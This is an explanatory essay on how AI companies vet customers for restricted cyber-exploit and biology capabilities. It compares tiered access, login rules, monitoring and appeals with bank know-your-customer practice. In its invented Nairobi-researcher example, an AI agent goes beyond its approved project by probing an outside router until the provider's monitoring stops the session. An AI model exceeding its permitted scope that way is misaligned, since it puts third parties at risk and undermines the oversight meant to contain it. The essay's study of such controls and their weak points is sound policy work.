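Since 5 November, OpenAI has also offered a model that even Red customers need separate approval to use. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Approved Defenders and Rates It Critical* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Cyber wrote working exploits for 948 Linux flaws, compared with 166 for GPT-5.6 Sol in the same setup. OpenAI rates GPT-6 Cyber's cyber abilities as Critical, up from High for GPT-5.6-Cyber. Customers must show that their security meets OpenAI's requirements, and can connect their software to the model only from approved internet addresses. The price excludes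 few organisations, since TrustList's *GPT-6-Cyber* (2026) lists it at $100 per million output tokens.

Anthropic has had three levels of access since October, and its *Cyber Verification Program* sets out the conditions. An individual shows a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. An organisation also gives its legal name, address and registration number. For the middle level, Red Team Access, a testing firm needs evidence such as an industry accreditation or a recent credit in the CVE list, the public catalogue of software flaws. Anthropic and the US government together review every applicant for the highest level, Specialized Access.

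| Level | Who can apply | Work it covers | Login rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daybreak Blue | Individuals and organisations | Malware analysis, incident response, checking flaws and fixes | Hardware security keys for individuals |
| Daybreak Red | Organisations | Advanced security tests, vulnerability research | Single sign-on, multi-factor login |
| Defense Access | Individuals and organisations | Much the same as Blue | Multi-factor login, phishing-resistant from 15 December |
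| Red Team Access | Organisations, up to 75 users | Penetration tests, writing exploits | Phishing-resistant login, company-controlled devices |
| Specialized Access | Organisations, up to 25 users | Tests of power grids, flight systems and bank transfer systems | The same, plus single sign-on and malware protection |

The login rules are stricter than most banks', because a thief with a verified account's password would otherwise get all the access the vetting was meant to protect. A hardware key stops a thief who has only tricked the owner into revealing a password. Anthropic also requires customers to replace API keys, the passwords that software uses to reach a model, at least every seven days.

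Anthropic and OpenAI both want to see what approved customers do, but both make exceptions. Anthropic requires data retention by default, though organisations already exempt from it for Claude Fable or Claude Mythos can keep zero data retention for internal work. OpenAI decides on zero data retention separately. Before their software can use GPT-6 Cyber, customers with zero data retention must set up Private Safety Processing, in which OpenAI's software checks conversations in the customer's own cloud account.

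Biology is at an earlier stage. In August, according to Anthropic's *Expanding support for scientists*, the company's Fable models still blocked professional questions about biology and drug development. Anthropic was setting up a programme with the US government to give life scientists access to Mythos-class models, and had enrolled the first participants. When it announced Claude Mythos 5.2 in November, it invited biomedical organisations to apply. Approval for cyber work doesn't loosen the biology safeguards.

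Neither company's programme page gives the number of applicants, refusals or customers caught misusing their access. The published figures mostly concern the benefits. Claims Journal's *Anthropic Opens Its Most Powerful AI Models to More Security Teams* (2026) reports that Anthropic's first partners for Mythos, in an initiative called Project Glasswing, found at least 129,000 verified software flaws between April and July. That figure strongly supports giving defenders access, but it doesn't measure how many attackers the vetting stopped or how many honest applicants it turned away.

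### Nine elements, one by one

The table shows whether each element of the banking model survives and which difference between banks and AI providers matters most to it.

| Element | Main difference | Does it carry over? | What a provider should do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity checks | People lend AI accounts more readily than bank accounts | As it is | Check documents as a bank does, and add strict login rules |
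| Statement of purpose | The record consists of conversations | In altered form | Ask for a target and an end date, and compare them with the conversations |
| Risk tiers | Amounts say little about danger | In altered form | Sort capabilities first and customers second |
| Enhanced checks | Nobody can take back an answer | In altered form | Ask for proof of skill and permission, before giving access |
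| Continuing monitoring | Attackers are rare, and agents exceed their instructions | In altered form | Look hardest at restricted capabilities, and stop the activity before accusing the customer |
| Record-keeping | Conversations reveal far more than payments | In altered form | Keep the approval file for years but the conversations only briefly |
| Suspicion reports | No agency or specific legal protection supports the provider | Hardly at all | Report clear threats, but not every odd question |
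| Exclusion | Refused users can find substitutes | In altered form | Withdraw the capability and leave ordinary access in place |
| Outside audit | No supervisor examines the vetting | Hardly at all so far | Let outsiders test the checks and publish the results |

Identity checks survive best because a passport establishes who a customer is for an AI provider just as it does for a bank. A blog post, *I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions on Violative Cyber Content*, compares Anthropic's programme to a bank's customer identification for this reason. But a confirmed identity can be a poor guide to intentions. In September, Anthropic reported that it had blocked scientists who used Claude in ways that could support biological weapons development. *Anthropic report* (Gounder, 2026) counts five cases. Checking the scientists' employment would presumably have confirmed their profession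 without revealing how they would use Claude.

A statement of purpose can be more useful to an AI provider than to a bank, because the provider can adjust what an account can do to fit the stated purpose. The nurse's stated purpose, "salary and household bills", had almost no effect on what the bank account could do. By contrast, Anthropic's *You have been approved into the Cyber Verification Program!* (2026), an approval email from September, says the company has adjusted the safeguards on particular accounts to allow the uses described in the application. However, lying to an AI provider doesn't carry the specific criminal penalties that lying to a bank often does.

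Enhanced checks for AI access need different questions from a bank's. A bank asks a risky customer where their money came from, but an AI provider would learn little from the answer about someone who wants to write exploits. Anthropic instead asks whether a red team (a group that plays the attacker in a test) has relevant certificates or published work, and whether someone with authority over the target approves each test beforehand.

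Tracing beneficial ownership has a close equivalent in AI access. A bank traces a company's beneficial owners because the account may really serve somebody else, and an AI provider has to ask who will receive the finished work. An October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* says Anthropic is more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers, because they may pass the capabilities on or use them for something else.

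Copying the banks' five-year record-keeping rule would be a mistake. A security firm's conversations with a model can describe flaws that its clients haven't fixed yet, so a five-year archive of them would be a very attractive target for thieves. The approval file is much less dangerous to keep. It records whom the provider admitted, on what evidence and for what purpose, which is what an auditor or a court would need later.

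No institution exists to receive suspicion reports or carry out outside audits, but audits would be much easier to set up. A reporting system would need an agency, legal protection for providers and a way to handle thousands of false alarms. An auditor could start by submitting applications from invented customers, some with forged credentials and some honest but unusual, and publishing how many of each were approved. The US government's role in Specialized Access is no substitute for an audit, because officials who help choose the customers can't independently judge those choices.

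### What to check first

A bank usually rates the customer, then decides how closely to watch the account. An AI provider should start with the capability, and both companies largely do. The same Blue customer gets fewer refusals from GPT-6 Sol but standard safeguards on the newer GPT-6.2 Astra. Starting with the capability reverses the banks' order but is consistent with their method, because FATF also counts the product as a risk factor.

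The order matters because vetting people is pointless when anyone can get the same help from an open-weight model. This order also spares most people from vetting.

In cybersecurity, capability alone isn't enough to decide access, because the same exploit can be a legitimate test of one company's server and a crime against another's. Anthropic partly handles this by defining Specialized Access by its targets, such as power grids. A sensible review would therefore consider the capability first, then the target and the permission to test it, and only then the customer's background. The second step matters less in biology, where a dangerous procedure is dangerous whatever its purpose.

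### Before access or after?

For answers, the checks have to come first. Agents allow some flexibility, because a provider can stop them halfway through a job.

Anthropic aims to decide on Defense Access in two days and on Red Team Access in two weeks, though heavy demand has slowed the Red Team reviews. An intruder can do a lot of damage in two days. In Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Launches Two-Tier Security Access Program Alongside GPT 5.6 Cyber*, Alex Goller of the security company Illumio credits Daybreak Blue with solving a problem that Hugging Face's team had in July, when it couldn't get frontier models to help it respond to the break-in. But Blue helps only organisations that apply before they are attacked, so hospitals and software platforms should arrange approval in advance, as they do insurance.

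The companies have found two good ways to make early approval safer and faster. OpenAI applies looser safeguards only after an administrator enables them and a user turns them on for a request, so an approved company isn't exposed the rest of the time. Anthropic gives applicants for a higher level any lower level they qualify for while it finishes the review.

### Approving a person or a project

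A bank approves a customer for years at a time. A provider could instead approve a single project, with a stated target and an end date. It could then check conversations against that target, and a scientist who changed direction would have to explain why. This would also limit the damage if a trusted employee turned hostile, since the approval would cover only that project.

However, reviewing projects takes far more labour than checking users. The restricted tier in the earlier example about false alarms had 10,000 accounts. If each user had two projects a year and each review took three hours, the provider would need 60,000 hours of work a year, or about 35 full-time reviewers. A half-hour yearly check of each user would need three reviewers. If only 500 users needed project approval, the provider would need about two reviewers in addition to those three.

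Project approval is also a poor fit for some work. An incident responder can't describe next month's attack, and a researcher looking for flaws doesn't know where they will turn up. It is probably best to renew ordinary restricted access every year for a person or team, and require project approval only for the most dangerous work.

Anthropic already does a little of this. A security firm needs a separate approval for each service or product it offers its clients, and Red Team customers can add only people from the team named in the application. For individual tests, Anthropic relies on the customer's own authorisation process, which saves labour but assumes the customer's staff follow it.

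### A researcher without an employer

An invented case shows how these choices work together. A security researcher in Nairobi has no employer and lives on bug bounties, which companies pay to outsiders who report flaws. The researcher has eleven credited discoveries on the CVE list. The researcher has now found a possible flaw in a popular home router, whose maker dismissed a previous report as minor, and wants a model to write a working exploit as proof.

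Neither company's rules fit this researcher well. OpenAI doesn't take individual applications for Daybreak Red, and in its August test, Blue made almost no difference to advanced requests. Anthropic's Defense Access would cover checking that the flaw is real, but writing exploits requires Red Team Access, which is only for organisations. A testing firm with one recent CVE credit in its own name can apply for it, but the researcher can't, despite having eleven.

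Individuals can get through the lower levels fairly easily. AppSec Santa (2026) describes a security researcher whom Anthropic's safeguards blocked in the morning and its verification programme approved that afternoon. This happened under an earlier version of the programme, which had a single level.

Suppose a provider assesses the researcher's request as a bank would. The file has a name, an address, a date of birth and a passport number. Searches of sanctions lists and the press turn up nothing. The stated purpose is "security research", the expected spending is $300 a month, and the researcher's income comes from irregular payments by nine companies in four countries. A bank might well rate the researcher as higher risk because of the foreign payments and the lack of a steady job.

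The file is weak evidence of what the researcher would do with an exploit, because somebody who sells exploits to criminals could have an identical one. It also doesn't show whether the researcher has handled earlier discoveries responsibly, whether the router test is allowed, or who will get the exploit when it works.

An adapted check would focus less on money and more on those questions. The provider looks up the eleven credits in the software makers' notices and asks two of the makers whether they have dealt with this person. The researcher names the router model and software version, and states that the tests will use two routers the researcher owns, on a network cut off from the internet. The router maker's published policy allows such tests. The researcher promises to send the router maker any working exploit within 14 days, and agrees that the provider may ask the maker whether it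 arrived. The approval lasts three months and works only with the researcher's hardware key.

In the fifth week, the researcher's agent tries to connect to a router at an outside address. The provider's software compares this with the approved project and stops the session. The log shows that the researcher had named only the two routers, and that the agent searched for a third to confirm its result. The provider restores access after the researcher repairs the network's isolation. If the provider had had only "security research" on file, its software would have had no particular basis for stopping the session.

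The maker later confirms that it has received the exploit, which gives the provider a record of the work from someone else, in addition to its own logs. If the report never arrived, the provider couldn't prove that the researcher had sold the exploit, but it could refuse the researcher's next project. It could also warn the maker directly, because the application identifies the product at risk.

A patient criminal could still pass the adapted check by reporting ten flaws honestly and selling the eleventh. The check also costs more. If it took four hours of staff time, the provider would make little or no profit for some time on a customer who spends $300 a month, which helps explain why providers prefer organisations. A bug bounty platform that already knows the researcher could save some of that time by vouching for them, as universities would for scientists under Feldman and colleagues'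 scheme.

### Who gets to defend themselves

The Nairobi researcher's difficulty is part of a wider objection that these programmes help large, well-connected defenders first. In April, only about 40 organisations had access to Claude Mythos Preview. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026) reports that the total rose to about 200 in June, with the new ones based in 15 countries. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* estimates that a major attack on most of the partners could affect more than 100 million people. Choosing partners by how many people an attack could affect is reasonable when places are scarce, but it gives a small town's water company low priority.

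OpenAI initially took a different position. According to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users*, the company planned in April to admit thousands of individuals and hundreds of security teams, and its researcher Fouad Matin said that nobody should be "picking winners and losers" in cybersecurity. By November, OpenAI was choosing a small group of customers for GPT-6 Cyber and had closed Red to individual applicants. The change is understandable because its models had become much more dangerous, but a company that restricts a powerful model inevitably gives some customers an advantage over others.

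Foreign defenders have a further problem because of where they are based. ERP Today's *life sciences AI* notes that Mythos 5 stayed limited to approved US organisations after the government lifted its export controls. Anthropic now considers the laws where an applicant operates, and whether somebody could divert the capabilities or a government could force the applicant to hand over access. These are fair concerns, and banks also treat some countries as riskier than others. But FATF publicly names the countries it considers high-risk, while Anthropic's page names none, so an applicant in Kenya can't tell how much its location matters. A foreign power company that wants Specialized Access also has to satisfy the US government, and its own government may not like that.

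The companies reply that defenders can benefit without direct access. Anthropic offers open-source projects free, regular security scans by its strongest models, and sends engineers to help protect power and water systems (Anthropic, 2026). Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* announces $35 million in credits for organisations that help open-source maintainers. OpenAI lets companies such as Cisco and CrowdStrike build its models into their security products, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model*.

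This is a good answer for people who mainly need protection. The water company probably has nobody who could use GPT-6 Cyber, and would gain more from a product that somebody else runs. But that answer doesn't suit the Nairobi researcher well, who contributes by looking where the big companies don't.

Another objection is that the companies deciding who gets access may have a conflict of interest. The Axios article links to an earlier piece that calls Anthropic and OpenAI cybersecurity's "kingmakers". Both companies are also expanding their own security products, so a start-up that applies for access may be applying to a competitor. Banks rarely have this conflict with the businesses they refuse. Anthropic also reserves the right to narrow or withdraw access "in our sole discretion" if it sees activity that violates its policies.

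The companies can fairly answer that somebody has to decide, and that they publish at least some of their criteria. Anthropic lets rejected applicants reapply after seven days and keep using its ordinary models. Leaving the decisions to the US government would replace the commercial conflict of interest with a political one, and would not help foreign applicants.

An independent appeal would be a better remedy. A small panel with members from several countries could review the evidence, hear the company's reasons and overrule a refusal. Only applicants who were refused access to restricted levels would use it, so it needn't be expensive. The panel would have to keep some reasons secret, because a detailed explanation of why a front company failed would help the next one pass. It could still tell an honest researcher what evidence was missing.
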